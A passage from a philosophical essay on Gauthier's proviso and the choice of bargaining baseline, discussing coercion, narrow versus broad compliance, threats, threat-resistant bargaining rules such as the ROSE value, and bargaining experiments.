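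The objection is fair if Gauthier hopes to persuade Rawls or Buchanan, neither of whom accepts the premise. It is weaker in an ordinary commercial dispute. Two firms that existed before they met will probably both accept that a joint venture should leave each better off than it would have been without the other. The proviso is impartial between such parties, even if Gauthier can't show that everyone has to start from the same idea of impartiality.

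### Coercion and the meaning of "worse off"

Gauthier bans bettering oneself by making others worse off, and an alternative rule would ban gains from coercion. Both rules need a baseline for comparison. In *Coercion* (1987), the philosopher Alan Wertheimer distinguished moral baselines, which compare how people fare with how they would fare if everyone acted as they should, from nonmoral baselines, which use some other comparison. A moral baseline assumes the morality that Gauthier hopes to derive, and although a nonmoral one avoids this, someone still has to choose which comparison to use.

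The law professor Robert Hale showed that this problem can reach private property itself. In *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923), he argued that property is a system of coercion. A factory owner can keep people out, or let them in on his own terms, and the state will enforce his decision. Workers coerce him in return by withholding their labour. If the state put public officials in charge of the factory, they would gain the owner's power, but there would be no less coercion. Hale meant this as a description, and he didn't think that calling an act coercive condemned it.

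Hale's essay has recently found new admirers among left-wing legal scholars and conservative critics of liberalism. Some use it to condemn markets, and others to show that regulation is no more coercive than the markets it regulates. These uses are hard to combine, because if all arrangements are equally coercive, their coerciveness is no reason to prefer one to another.

Critics call this result baseline nihilism, and they test Hale's argument by applying it to rights over the body. The state also enforces a person's right to keep others from using her body. By Hale's reasoning, someone who refuses to give a dying stranger a kidney coerces the stranger, just as a factory owner coerces the people he shuts out. Hale could accept such conclusions, since he only wanted to deny that laissez-faire was free of coercion, but an arbitrator couldn't, because if she excluded every gain from coercion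 in this sense, she would have to exclude what people get by refusing to work for nothing.

Gauthier's test avoids this result, although the comparison it uses is nonmoral. Refusing the stranger a kidney doesn't make him worse off than he would be if the person with the healthy kidney had never existed. A worker who stays at home takes nothing from the employer that he would have had without her, and the same is true of an owner who keeps people out of a factory that nobody else would have built. But others might have used the land under the factory if the owner had never come, and on Torek's reading of the test, keeping them off it leaves them worse off. The test therefore supports Hale's view of some land but contradicts his view of bodies and many of the things people make.

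So "worse off" can have a definite meaning before anyone has settled what people's rights are, at least once someone has decided how long the imagined absence lasts. Hubin and Lambeth complain that Gauthier leaves this unclear. Even with a definite meaning, the test may give a bad result. Suppose a town's only employer pays barely enough to live on for dangerous work. If nobody could make a living there without him, his workers are better off than they would be in his absence, so he passes the test, though many people would still say that he coerces them.

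One could instead treat coercion as a matter of degree, which is a sensible way to judge an employer or a law but doesn't produce a bargaining baseline. The seriousness of coercion would depend on the importance of the options people lose, the alternatives they still have, and how directly one person controls another. The employer's coercion would be serious, and that of a homeowner who keeps strangers off her lawn would be negligible. But to divide a surplus, the arbitrator needs a starting amount for each party, so she would still have to decide whether the workers start from nothing or from the wage that a second employer would have paid.

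## Judging whether self-interested parties would insist on the proviso

A contractarian has to give the baseline a definite meaning and show that self-interested people would keep an agreement based on it. Hobbes's Fool grants that people make covenants but asks whether it might sometimes be reasonable to break them. As Uzan-Milofsky explains, Hobbes gave a political answer, a sovereign strong enough to punish the Fool. Gauthier wants a moral answer, in which people keep their agreements without coercion. He thinks they will do so only if the terms exclude gains from predation.

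### The masters and the slaves

Gauthier makes the point with a story about masters and slaves. The masters live off the slaves' labour, but forcing people to work burdens the masters and makes the slaves miserable. Both sides could gain if the masters gave up coercion and the slaves promised to go on serving. The slaves may well agree in order to escape the beatings. Once they are free, though, they have no reason to keep the bargain, because the coercion that made it attractive has gone.

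Suppose coercion leaves a master with 5 units and a slave with 1, and wastes another 4. If they end the coercion and split the saving equally, the master gets 7 and the slave gets 3. But once free, she could make 4 by farming alone, so she gains 2 by agreeing to the deal and another 1 by leaving afterwards. The master could keep his overseers on call to stop her, but paying them would reduce the saving.

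Not every bargain from a coerced baseline gives the weaker party a reason to leave once the coercion stops. Under the conflict baseline, the producer gets 4.75 by working with the fighter and would get only 4 by working alone, so she does better to stay even after he disarms. But she does have a reason to renegotiate, because her fallback has risen from 2 to 4 and an equal split from the new baselines would give her 6. Gauthier claims only that cooperation without the proviso tends to be unstable, which seems right as long as the weaker party's position improves once the coercion stops.

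Whether the stronger party should care about the proviso depends on how much he would lose by enforcing the bargain. Ben gets 70 if his seizure of Ada's field counts toward the baseline and 50 if it doesn't. Suppose Ada would keep the fair agreement, which excludes the seizure, without being watched, but would cheat on the other one whenever she could. Ben should then prefer the fair agreement if he would lose more than 20 by guarding against her cheating. If a court will enforce whatever she signs at little loss to him, he doesn't have this reason to prefer it.

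### From keeping one's word to refusing bad terms

The story is incomplete because a constrained maximizer keeps agreements even when she would gain by breaking them. The freed slave gained from her agreement, so Gauthier can't release her from it just by pointing out that she would now do better to leave. He has to show that a rational person would commit herself only to fair agreements.

In Koons's account, Gauthier first assumes that people can change how they make decisions. Someone can resolve to keep her agreements, which has much the same effect as coming to hate breaking her word more than anything else. He also assumes that people are translucent, meaning that others have a reasonably good chance of telling what kind of person they are dealing with.

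The stakes determine how often people must detect cheats for honesty to be the better policy. Suppose a partnership is worth 3 to an honest person, and cheating an honest partner is worth 5. If honest people recognize one another 80% of the time and mistake a cheat for an honest person 30% of the time, each meeting with an honest person is worth an average of 2.4 to someone honest and 1.5 to a cheat. Cheating becomes the better policy if cheats pass as honest more than 48% of the time.

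As Koons points out, this would only show that it pays to be trustworthy. A trustworthy person might still accept terrible terms and keep to them. Gauthier calls this broad compliance, the disposition to cooperate on any terms that are better for oneself than no cooperation. A narrowly compliant person cooperates only on terms that give her at least a fair share.

Gauthier argues for narrow compliance by first supposing that broad compliance is rational. Other people could then profit by insisting on more than a fair share, because a broad complier would give in. Suppose the producer and the fighter are at peace, so that she would make 4 units alone and he would make 2. If she is broadly compliant, he can insist on 5.9 of the 10 units they make together and leave her with 4.1. If she is narrowly compliant and measures fairness from the absence baseline, she will refuse anything below 6, and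 he gains nothing by asking for more than 4.

In a society of narrow compliers, who cooperate only on fair terms, nobody would profit from demanding more than a fair share, so Gauthier concludes that each person has reason to be just. He measures a fair share from a baseline without predation, as the proviso requires, so people who insist on fair terms in his sense are also insisting on the proviso.

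### Free riders on other people's refusals

Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman objected in 1987 that a rational person would let others hold out for fair terms. Broad compliers benefit from the deterrence that narrow compliers provide, and they can also trade with the people narrow compliers turn away. Koons, who accepts the objection, calls those people unjust, meaning that they keep their promises but only make deals that give them most of the gains.

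In a society where nearly everyone is broadly compliant, some people will gain by becoming unjust. But two unjust people can't make a deal with each other, so each has fewer partners as their numbers grow. The mix settles where nobody gains by switching between broad compliance and injustice. A lone narrow complier in this society would lose all her dealings with the unjust and hardly reduce their number. In one of Koons's games, a third player is unjust and the other two settle into being broadly compliant half the time and unjust the other half, for an average payoff of 2 each. Either would average only 1 by switching to narrow compliance.

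Suppose nearly everyone is narrowly compliant and a few people are unjust. Anyone who becomes broadly compliant can trade with those few as well, and her change does almost nothing to encourage injustice. But the same is true for everyone else. In Koons's three-person game, each player gets 5 when all are narrow. If two of them turn broad, everyone still gets 5, so their change seems harmless. The third can then turn unjust and get 6, which leaves the other two with 3 each.

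Kraus and Coleman allow for one situation in which staying narrow is advantageous. A society might reach a point where one more person turning broad would greatly increase the number of unjust people, and everyone still narrow would then have reason to stay narrow. But many people would have turned broad by then, so this isn't the universal narrow compliance that Gauthier expected.

Koons reduces the problem to a choice between two people. Each cell lists the first person's payoff first.

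| | Second person is narrow | Second person is broad |
|---|---|---|
| First person is narrow | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| First person is broad | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by making one choice whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither made it. By being broad rather than narrow, the first person gets 3 instead of 2 if the second is narrow, and 1 instead of 0 if the second is broad. Both therefore choose broad compliance and get 1 each, although they would have got 2 each if both had been narrow.

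Koons supports the table with a story about four people that doesn't quite match it. In the story, two people choose between narrow and broad compliance, and the other two between broad compliance and injustice. One narrow complier is enough to stop one of the second pair from turning unjust. The lone narrow complier can then deal fairly with two people, just as she could when both of the first pair were narrow, so it isn't clear why her payoff should fall from 2 to 0. If it stayed at 2, she would do better to remain narrow than to turn broad and get 1, so one of the first pair would stay narrow and the other would free-ride.

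The table fits a large society better, if its columns stand for what most other people do. In a large society, one person's refusal deters hardly anyone, and a narrow complier among broad ones has to turn away many unjust partners. The objection is therefore strongest for a small trader in a big market, and weaker for a major buyer whose refusal could make a supplier change its terms.

### Refusing those who deal with the unjust

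Koons's repair is to punish the free riders, which he notes Peter Danielson also proposed. Narrow compliers should refuse to deal with the unjust and with anyone who accepts unjust terms. The producer would turn the fighter away as long as he demanded the lion's share, and she would also stop trading with a neighbour who gave in to him. Trade unions do something similar in a secondary boycott, when they pressure firms that do business with an employer they are in dispute with.

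Koons calls a person's compliance recursively narrow if she joins a scheme only when it gives her at least a fair share and every other member has the same disposition. Koons builds this disposition in levels to avoid the circularity of my having to know your disposition before I can settle mine. Level 0 is ordinary narrow compliance. Someone at level 1 also insists on fair terms, but deals only with people who meet the standard of level 0. Someone at level 2 deals only with people who meet the standard of level 1, and so on. The full disposition satisfies every level.

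Danielson (1988), in *The Visible Hand of Morality*, deals with the same kind of circle in a rule he calls selfsame cooperation, which tells a person to cooperate with anyone who follows that rule towards him. Danielson wrote it as a computer program. If two such programs each tried to work out what the other would do, they could wait for each other forever, so each one checks whether the other's rules contain the right clause instead. Danielson notes that the biologist John Maynard Smith arrived at a similar rule for a stable social contract, under which members promise to cooperate, to join in punishing defectors, and to treat anyone who doesn't join in as a defector.

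The proposal that Koons attributes to Danielson stops at level 1. It excludes broad compliers but accepts ordinary narrow compliers, even though they still deal with broad ones. Koons thinks people in such a society would drop to level 0, where they would benefit from others shunning broad compliers without sharing the burden of shunning them. They would then become broadly compliant, and finally unjust. He therefore requires every level, which means shunning even a scrupulously fair person who is less strict about whom else she deals with.

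With this change, the choice between two people looks like this:

| | Second person is narrow | Second person is broad |
|---|---|---|
| First person is narrow | 3, 3 | 0, 1 |
| First person is broad | 1, 0 | 2, 2 |

The figures in both tables can be read as rankings, from 0 for the worst outcome to 3 for the best. The payoffs to two narrow compliers have risen from 2 to 3 because turning broad alone has become much less attractive. The rise doesn't mean they have become more productive. Someone who turns broad alone gains access to an unjust partner but loses a fair one, and Koons reasonably assumes that this is a net loss.

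Both matching patterns are now stable. If the other person is narrow, you get 3 by being narrow and 1 by being broad. If the other is broad, you get 2 by being broad and 0 by being narrow. Both people prefer that both be narrow, but each has reason to be narrow only if she expects the other to be. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Uzan-Milofsky reports that in the 1990s Gauthier decided that a theory of rational cooperation had to solve an assurance game rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

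### Expectation and luck

The repair shows that a society of strict narrow compliers could hold together, but someone who lives in a different kind of society may still have no reason to become a narrow complier. If we treat the figures in the second table as amounts, she should comply narrowly only if she thinks the other person is more than 50% likely to do the same. If being the only narrow complier left her with −2 instead of 0, she would need to be more than two-thirds sure.

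Two people who can talk to each other may find it easy to give this assurance, but it is harder when more people have to change at once. In Koons's repaired three-person game, the alternative to universal narrow compliance is a stable pattern in which two unjust people get 4 each and one broad complier gets 1. All three would get 5 if everyone were narrow, but anyone who switched alone would get 0. If two switched together, they would get only 2 each, so an unjust person would still lose by switching.

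The players' reasoning doesn't determine which of them gets the 1. They are equally rational, and for each player there is a stable pattern that puts that player in the bad position, so the outcome depends on history or luck. This is awkward for Gauthier, who objects that unfair cooperation undermines people's equal rationality. Danielson suspected that Gauthier relied too much on equal rationality, calling it "a suspiciously moral assumption".

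The strict rule also requires people to judge one another very accurately. Suppose they judge a stranger's disposition correctly nine times out of ten. To join a scheme of ten people, each member has to approve the other nine. Even if all nine qualify, she would misjudge at least one of them, and so wrongly refuse to join, about 61% of the time. A strict society would need public records or reputations, or would have to tolerate some mistakes, which would let free riders back in.

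The same boycott would protect any other shared standard of fairness, including one that counted stolen fields in the bargaining baseline. Koons's repair therefore supports insisting on the proviso where enough people already do so.

Moehler, who also starts from Hobbes, thinks people who wanted a stable peace would choose different terms. The agents in his theory don't know whether they will be the stronger or the weaker party in future conflicts, but they know everyone will use whatever advantage they have. They want shares to follow bargaining power, as Nash's rule allows, except that everyone should get enough to live on if there are enough goods in dispute. Suppose a fight over 10 units would leave the weaker party with 0 and the stronger with 8. Splitting the 2-unit surplus equally would give them 1 and 9. If the weaker party needed 2 to survive, the split under Moehler's floor would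 be 2 and 8.

Moehler intends this rule only for conflicts in which shared moral rules and all other peaceful means have failed, but it shows that a concern for stability doesn't automatically favour the proviso. Gauthier asks which terms the weak would keep once nobody was coercing them, whereas Moehler asks which terms the strong would keep while they still had the power to break them. An arbitrator has to consider both. Terms that satisfy only the weaker party may not last if the stronger party can easily go back to coercion.

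### An agreement that nobody made

So far, the argument has been about whether people would keep an agreement once they had made it. But people have never all met to agree on the terms of morality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hume raised the decisive objection to historical contract theories, which is that our ancestors' consent doesn't bind us. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin made a related objection in 1975, that a hypothetical agreement is no agreement at all.

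Suppose that in spring Ada would have paid 5 for insurance against hail, but nobody offered it, and the summer was mild. An insurer can't collect the 5 in autumn by pointing out that she would have agreed. She had reason to pay when the weather was uncertain and she would have got cover in return, but she has none now.

Gauthier says that the slaves have no reason to keep an agreement they really made, yet that rational people should keep to a fair agreement nobody has made. He explains the difference by saying that the slaves agreed only because they were coerced. But what people would agree to depends on their circumstances, so he needs to explain why the agreement they would make in the circumstances he specifies has authority over them. He can't answer that those circumstances are the fair ones if fairness is what he hopes to derive.

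As Lehning pointed out, Gauthier's bargainers start with rights they never agreed on, so the proviso can't get its authority from a bargain, even an imaginary one.

Some contractarians reply that the contract isn't meant to bind anyone directly. The Encyclopedia describes this defence, which draws on *Morals by Agreement*, as using the contract as a thought experiment to find out what practical rationality requires. This makes sense when the imagined bargain resembles the one the parties would really have. Two firms with well-known alternatives can avoid months of haggling by working out where it would end and signing that agreement. But if the producer and the fighter really haggled, the fighter would start from the raid he could carry out. Gauthier's imagined bargain removes that option, so the fighter can't learn from its result what he could expect from a real one.

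Koons's repair offers a better answer for people who already live among strict narrow compliers. Their neighbours watch them and will shun them if they deal unfairly, which gives them a reason to be fair now without having to imagine that they agreed to anything. But it is a reason to follow whatever standard their neighbours enforce, even if Gauthier's bargainers would choose another.

A further difficulty is that even if it was rational for people to become disposed to keep fair agreements, it may not be rational for them to keep one when they would gain by breaking it and nobody would ever know. Gauthier thinks it is rational to act on any disposition that it is rational to have. This is much harder to accept when people are keeping to terms that nobody offered them, in return for benefits they may never have received, than when they have actually gained from being trusted.

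### Gauthier's later answer

Nobody could hold the bargaining session Gauthier describes. In 2013, he responded to this problem by asking what terms you would accept if you could, impossibly, choose them together with your fellow humans. He argued that following those terms brings society "as close as is possible to the status of a voluntary association". On this view, the imagined agreement matters because it is the nearest substitute for everyone's actual consent.

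This is an attractive ideal, but it isn't obvious why a purely self-interested person should care about it. The fighter gets 5.25 from the conflict baseline and 4 under the proviso. He may not want to live in anything like a voluntary association, or may not want it enough to give up 1.25 units. Gauthier could point out that willing partners are easier to deal with than unwilling ones. But that returns him to the case of the masters and slaves, and to the question of how many resources enforcement would require.

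Gauthier (2013), in *Achieving Pareto-Optimality*, also argues that rational people should cooperate to reach an agreed Pareto-optimal outcome, rather than each choosing what is best for themselves given what the others are doing. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if nobody could do better without someone else doing worse.

In one of Koons's games, two people will bargain from whatever positions they have reached, and each can first try to improve his own by preying on the other. If neither does, each ends up with 3. If both do, each ends up with 2. If only one does, the predator gets 4 and the victim gets 1. Each does better by preying, whatever the other does, so both prey and end up with 2. On Gauthier's new account, they should instead aim for something better, since both could have 3.

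But Pareto-optimality doesn't rule out one-sided predation. When one person gets 4 and the other gets 1, the victim can't do better unless the predator does worse, so that outcome is optimal too. So is any division of the 10 units between the producer and the fighter, even one that leaves the producer with almost nothing. Gauthier relies on his revised principle of division to choose among such outcomes, but that principle still measures gains from a baseline, so the fighter can still ask why his raid shouldn't count towards it.

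Gauthier no longer claimed to derive this principle from the usual theory of rational choice, in which each person maximizes the satisfaction of his own preferences. Moehler agrees that such a derivation is impossible, according to an abstract in Virginia Tech's *Michael Moehler Publishes on Rational Choice Theory* (2016). But he thinks the usual theory can still justify a different principle for dividing goods among people who share no moral ideals. He also holds that a contractarian must always add assumptions about the situation in which people choose, and that this is harmless as long as the assumptions aren't moral.

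It is doubtful that Gauthier's new assumptions pass that test. In 2006, Uzan-Milofsky had already criticized his idea that fully rational people pursue mutual advantage rather than their individual benefit. She argued that this gives everyone equal bargaining power from the start and builds impartiality into the definition of rationality. The criticism applies at least as well to his 2013 argument. Someone who wants to live with others on terms they could all accept has a good reason to leave the proceeds of predation out of the baseline. The fighter may not want to live on such terms, and Gauthier can call him irrational only by assuming that rationality requires people to care about what others would accept.

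## Deciding whether raids and threats should count

Gauthier's proviso also has a defence that appeals only to the fighter's own interests. Raids use up effort and goods, and so do the walls and guards that keep raiders out. If the baseline rewards raiding, everyone has to put resources into attack and defence, and even the raiders may end up with less than they would have had in peace.

### The argument from waste

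Suppose an arbitrator counts the fighter's raid, so that the producer gets 4.75 of the 10 units they make together and the fighter gets 5.25. The split depends on the gap between their baselines. If the fighter spends half a unit on a sword that widens the gap by 2, his share rises by 1, for a net gain of half a unit. The producer can gain the same amount by spending half a unit on a wall that narrows the gap by 2. If both do this, the gap returns to its original size, leaving the producer with 4.25 and the fighter with 4.75. Either would then lose another half unit by stopping alone.

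Koons states the argument more generally on Gauthier's behalf. He compares two versions of his game of predation before bargaining. In the original, both people prey on each other and each ends up with a payoff of 2. In the other, the baseline excludes gains from predation. In each pair of payoffs, the first person's is listed first.

| What they do before bargaining | Baseline excludes gains from predation | Baseline includes gains from predation |
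|---|---|---|
| Neither preys | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Only the first preys | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |
| Both prey | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

When the baseline excludes gains from predation, nobody does better by preying on a neighbour. Someone with a peaceful neighbour gets 3 by staying peaceful and 2 by preying, and someone with a predatory neighbour gets 2 either way. Both would rather have 3 than the 2 they get when the gains count, so they should choose the proviso that excludes them.

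Oddly, a lone predator leaves the pair with 5 units in total under one baseline but 4 under the other, although the predation is the same. An equal division of 5 would give each of them 2.5. A lone predator still wouldn't gain by preying, so the correction doesn't change the conclusion.

### A conflict that never takes place

Koons thinks the argument fails because it assumes that a conflict baseline has to reflect an actual conflict. People could instead calculate how a conflict would go and bargain from the result. He distinguishes two versions of this calculated baseline. The investment-sensitive version counts the weapons and defences people have, so it still rewards them for arming. The investment-insensitive version leaves out everything they have invested in attack and defence, and keeps only their "native, raw talents, abilities, and vulnerabilities".

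An arbitrator using the investment-insensitive baseline would ignore the sword and the wall. She would credit the fighter with the raid he could carry out unaided, which gives 4.75 and 5.25 again. Neither party can improve these terms by arming, so neither arms, and they waste no more than they would under the proviso. The fighter gets his share for being able to raid, whether or not he does.

This is a good reply to the argument from waste. Waste is a reason not to reward actual raids, but paying a strong man for his strength need not waste anything, so anyone who objects to that payment needs a different reason.

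Koons's baseline also has difficulties. The fighter may owe his strength to years of hunting, and his axe may be as useful for fighting as for splitting logs. If the arbitrator counts strength gained through training, people will train, but excluding it requires her to estimate how strong the fighter would have been without training. The absence baseline also requires some guesswork, but she can often find out what each party produced alone.

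More seriously, ignoring weapons undermines Koons's main reason for using a conflict baseline, which was to keep people from leaving the agreement. A fighter who leaves keeps his sword, so if it would bring him 3 in a real conflict, he will compare his share with 3, not with the 2.5 he could win unarmed. The hypothetical baseline may still give him more reason to stay than the proviso would, since it offers him 5.25 and the proviso offers 4. But an arbitrator who aims to keep him from leaving should consider what he could actually win with his weapons, and that gives him a reason to arm.

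### Agreeing to disarm

The waste also gives people a reason to make an agreement, but Gauthier needs a condition that holds before they make one. Mack (1992), in *Gauthier on Rights and Economic Rent*, raises this point about two people who could gain from a pact not to attack each other but have nothing else to offer. In one passage, Gauthier ties the proviso to the prospect of beneficial cooperation, which suggests it wouldn't protect these two. Elsewhere, he counts avoiding destructive conflict as cooperation. That gives them a reason to stop fighting, but as Mack observes, the ban on aggression then results from their agreement and isn't something they had to accept before they could agree.

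If a ban on raiding requires agreement, the fighter can ask for something in return, as in Buchanan's disarmament contract, where the producer pays him a tribute. In his 1988 response, *The Gauthier Enterprise*, Buchanan shared Gauthier's vision of a liberal order but didn't think Gauthier had succeeded in grounding it in rational choice. He thought Gauthier's book worked better as a case for adopting a moral outlook. The argument from waste fits this verdict, since it gives the fighter a reason to want peace but no reason to accept it without a tribute.

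Gauthier answered that the weaker party stops paying once the stronger party disarms. Binmore's example of an inefficient firm suggests a way round this problem. To run the firm better, managers and workers must give up established privileges, and they do so in stages because they don't trust each other. If one side demands new terms partway through, the position they have reached becomes the new baseline. Binmore shows that such demands leave the original terms unchanged only if the baseline moves in a straight line towards the final outcome.

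Under the conflict baseline, the producer and the fighter start with 2 and 2.5 and finish with 4.75 and 5.25. Each gains 2.75, so their fallbacks have to rise by equal amounts at every stage. If the fighter gave up all his weapons on the first day, the fallbacks would jump to 4 and 2, and the producer could demand 6. The fighter would avoid this by giving up his means of attack only as fast as he received something lasting in exchange, such as land. Gauthier's masters lose their hold on the slaves because they give up coercion all at once in return for a promise. Unequal terms can last longer than his story implies if the stronger party gives up coercion gradually and there is something lasting to receive in exchange.

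### Threats that hurt the person who makes them

Killing the producer, unlike raiding her stores, is useful to the fighter only as a threat. Gauthier leaves such threats out of the baseline both because nobody should believe them and because everybody would gain from a ban.

Binmore agrees with Gauthier about credibility more than his criticism suggests. He points out that announcing a commitment isn't enough to make one, because something has to enforce it. He illustrates this with a game in which Adam makes a single offer and Eve can only accept or refuse. Eve might announce that she will refuse anything below an equal share. If Adam believed her, he would offer an equal share. But once he has made a low offer, she does better to take it than to get nothing, so he has no reason to believe her.

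The fighter's threat fails in the same way. After the producer refuses his terms, he only loses a unit by killing her. To make the threat believable, he would need an arrangement he couldn't call off, such as a hired killer with orders to act unless a deal is signed.

Unfortunately for Gauthier, Eve's announcement also resembles narrow compliance, the disposition to refuse less than a fair share. If the fighter offers the producer 4.1 units and she could make 4 alone, she loses a tenth of a unit by refusing. A fighter who reasons like Adam will expect her to give in. Gauthier replies that she can make herself the kind of person who refuses, and that other people can see what kind of person she is. Viminitz responds that agents who can bind themselves to cooperate can also bind themselves to do harm, so the fighter could make himself the kind of person who carries out his threats, and others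 could see that too.

Binmore avoids the problem because he finds it indefensible to suppose that people can make unbreakable commitments without a mechanism to enforce them. He therefore rejects both committed threats and Gauthier's constrained maximizers. Binmore and Viminitz are each consistent, but Gauthier needs commitments to be possible when people are keeping agreements or refusing bad terms, and impossible when they are threatening each other.

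The two differ in their effects. The producer's refusal leaves the fighter with 2, which is what he would have had without her, while the killing leaves her with 0, when she would have had 4 without him. Many people would think this difference is the important one, but it comes from the absence comparison, so an argument for the proviso can't rely on it without assuming that the comparison is the right one.

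### Whether everyone gains from a ban

Gauthier's argument for a ban is stronger. Threats are dangerous to make, because the person who makes one may have to carry it out. Suppose that when threats count, there is some probability *q* that the talks fail and the fighter kills the producer as he said he would. He then expects

5.5(1 − *q*) + 1*q* = 5.5 − 4.5*q*.

If a ban on threats leaves him with the conflict baseline and no risk of failure, he gets 5.25, so he gains from the ban once *q* exceeds about 5.6%. Since misunderstandings and bluffs are common, even a ruthless fighter might support the ban.

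But this ban covers only harming others at a loss to oneself, not the raid. He would prefer the absence baseline, which gives him 4, only if he thought the talks had more than a one-in-three chance of ending in a killing. Even then, he would do better by banning threats and keeping credit for his raid. So the argument rules out the threat point as a baseline but doesn't settle the choice between the conflict baseline and the proviso.

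Commitment doesn't settle that choice either, because both parties can commit. The producer can commit to refusing anything less than the 6 units she would get under the proviso, and the fighter can commit to refusing anything less than 5.25. They can't both get what they demand. Suppose the fighter raids if they fail to agree, and they settle halfway between the two sets of terms if neither commits.

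| | Fighter insists on his terms | Fighter is flexible |
|---|---|---|
| Producer insists on the proviso | 2, 2.5 | 6, 4 |
| Producer is flexible | 4.75, 5.25 | 5.375, 4.625 |

The producer and the fighter each want to insist if the other will give way, but would rather give way than have both insist. Whichever of them commits first does well if the other finds out in time. To show that rational people would insist on the proviso, Gauthier would have to explain why the producer's commitment should prevail over the fighter's.

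If neither can move first, the fighter has the advantage. When the other party insists, the producer loses 2.75 by insisting too, while the fighter loses only 1.5. She should therefore insist only if she thinks the chance that he will is below about 19%, whereas he can insist if he thinks the chance that she will is up to about 29%. The party that would suffer less from a breakdown can risk being more stubborn, and under predation that tends to be the stronger party.

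### Bargaining rules that resist threats

Some recent work looks for a rule of division that gives people nothing for making threats. Much of it starts from the cooperative-competitive (CoCo) value, which combines what the parties can achieve together with what each could achieve in a contest against the other. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, part of an online series on bargaining theory, describes a contest in which the parties split into two coalitions and each tries to maximize its own utility minus the other's.

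With only two parties, each coalition has one member, and the contest is the one Nash used to find the best threats. The fighter's best move is to kill the producer, so he gets 5.5. A rule like this gives people an incentive to look for new ways to hurt each other, even ones that would hurt everyone if used.

An alternative called the ROSE value removes part of this incentive. If each party is given a button that destroys some of the other's utility without benefiting its owner, the payoffs under the ROSE value stay the same, however powerful the buttons are. So the fighter could not improve his terms by acquiring a new means of destruction.

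The raid differs because it brings him half a unit. The result about buttons applies only to destruction that doesn't benefit the destroyer, so it gives no reason to exclude what he could gain from the raid.

Resistance to threats also sometimes takes away gains that the proviso would let people keep. Suppose a baker has a loaf that he can only sell to Alice or throw away, and she would pay up to 5 for it. Neither gains anything without the other, so the absence baseline is zero for both, and splitting the gains from the sale equally sets the price at 2.50. Under the ROSE value, she pays a cent. Throwing the loaf away would hurt her without helping him, so his power to do it earns him almost nothing, just as a fighter should earn nothing from the power to kill.

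That seems hard on an honest baker. He can protect himself by settling the price before he bakes, when refusing would still save him the flour and the work. But an arbitrator usually arrives after the baking, and would have to decide whether refusing to share what one has made is a threat. Under Gauthier's test, the baker may clearly keep his loaf, because Alice is no worse off than she would be without him.

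Some conditional threats, in which the harm depends on how the other party responds, can still affect the ROSE value. Unlike the CoCo value, the ROSE value can also allow several solutions to the same bargaining problem. The parties might then go back to threatening each other over which solution to use, as the producer and the fighter do when each insists on a different baseline.

Economists have made progress on the narrower problem of threats by groups. Ray and Vohra (2024) start from conditions like Nash's and ask what the settlement should be when some of the parties could leave together. They conclude that what a group could get by leaving should constrain the settlement, but shouldn't be subtracted from the members' payoffs as a baseline is.

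Suppose three farmers can make 12 units together and nothing alone, but two of them could make 9 without the third. An equal split gives everyone 4, but the pair would leave because their combined 8 is less than the 9 they could make themselves. If their threat to leave is treated as a constraint, the pair get just enough to stay, 4.5 each, and the third farmer gets 3. If it were treated as a baseline, the pair would start with 4.5 each and all three would split the remaining 3 units equally, so the pair would end up with 5.5 each and the third farmer with 1.

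An arbitrator might like to treat the fighter's raid this way. He already gets 4 under the absence baseline, more than the 2.5 he could get by raiding, so the raid wouldn't change the terms. But Ray and Vohra limit this treatment to groups. Each individual still has a disagreement point, which their rule subtracts as Nash's does, and somebody has to decide whether the fighter's is 2 or 2.5. None of these rules selects the proviso, but an arbitrator can use them to deal with threats once she has decided what each party is entitled to start from.

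### Earned and unearned positions in the laboratory

The theories above assume that people bargain for as much as their position allows. Experiments suggest that they often don't, and that how they got that position matters.

Hoffman and Spitzer (1985), in *Entitlements, Rights, and Fairness*, followed up a puzzling result from one of their earlier experiments. Two people bargained face to face, each knowing what the other stood to gain. The winner of a coin toss could take $12 without the loser's consent, leaving the loser nothing. If they cooperated, they could share $14. Starting from baselines of $12 and $0, an equal split of the $2 surplus gives the winner $13 and the loser $1. The pairs typically settled on $7 each, so the winners accepted $5 less than they could have taken.

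Hoffman and Spitzer suspected that winners didn't think a coin toss gave them a right to the better position. In a working paper (Hoffman and Spitzer 1983), they had hypothesized more generally that people's behaviour depends on whether they think the way an entitlement was allocated makes it fair to treat it as a right. In the new experiment, some subjects won the position in a game of skill, and the experimenters told some that they had earned it. Winners who had earned their position drove much harder bargains.

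This result bears on the premise that any party able to enforce a baseline will bargain from it, since the coin-toss winners could have enforced theirs but mostly didn't. The result also supports Torek's doubts about goods that fall from the sky, because the subjects gave little weight to a position they owed to luck. They seem to have used equality as their baseline until somebody did something to deserve more.

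The experiment is weaker evidence for the proviso. None of the winners had taken anything from their partners, so it didn't compare a baseline that includes plunder with one that excludes it. A raider might regard his loot as earned, since raiding takes skill. The sums were also small, and people who give up $5 in front of a stranger may not give up something as valuable as a field.

Schurter and Wilson (2009), in *Justice and Fairness in the Dictator Game*, later examined a related idea using a game in which one person decides how to divide some money and the other has to accept. They compared four treatments to separate justice from fairness, which people often conflate, and concluded that justice is what makes property rights legitimate in this game. The result fits Hoffman and Spitzer's view that people care about how someone got a position as well as how equal the outcome is. But since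 nobody can refuse in a dictator game, it can't show which baseline people would insist on when bargaining.

### Producing and taking in the laboratory

Other experiments let subjects take from one another. Duffy and Kim (2003), in *Anarchy in the Laboratory (and the Role of the State)*, had groups of ten students choose in each of 30 rounds whether to produce or to take from those who did. Producers also chose how much of their time to spend on defence. The instructions used neutral labels such as "Type A" and "Type B", so subjects did not have to think of themselves as thieves.

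The payoffs came from a model in which producers who spend more time on defence produce less but keep a larger share of it. If all ten people produced and spent no time on defence, each would earn $6 a round, but anyone who then switched to predation would do very well. In equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing only their own choice, seven people are predators and earn 60 cents each, and three are producers who spend 70% of their time on defence and earn 41 cents each. The average is about 54 cents, so predation and defence destroy roughly nine-tenths of what the group could have earned.

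In a second version, an eleventh student chose what share of their time all producers had to spend on defence, and earned the same as a producer. The theory predicts that this student will choose 80%, which is just enough to make predation unprofitable, so everyone will produce and earn $1.20.

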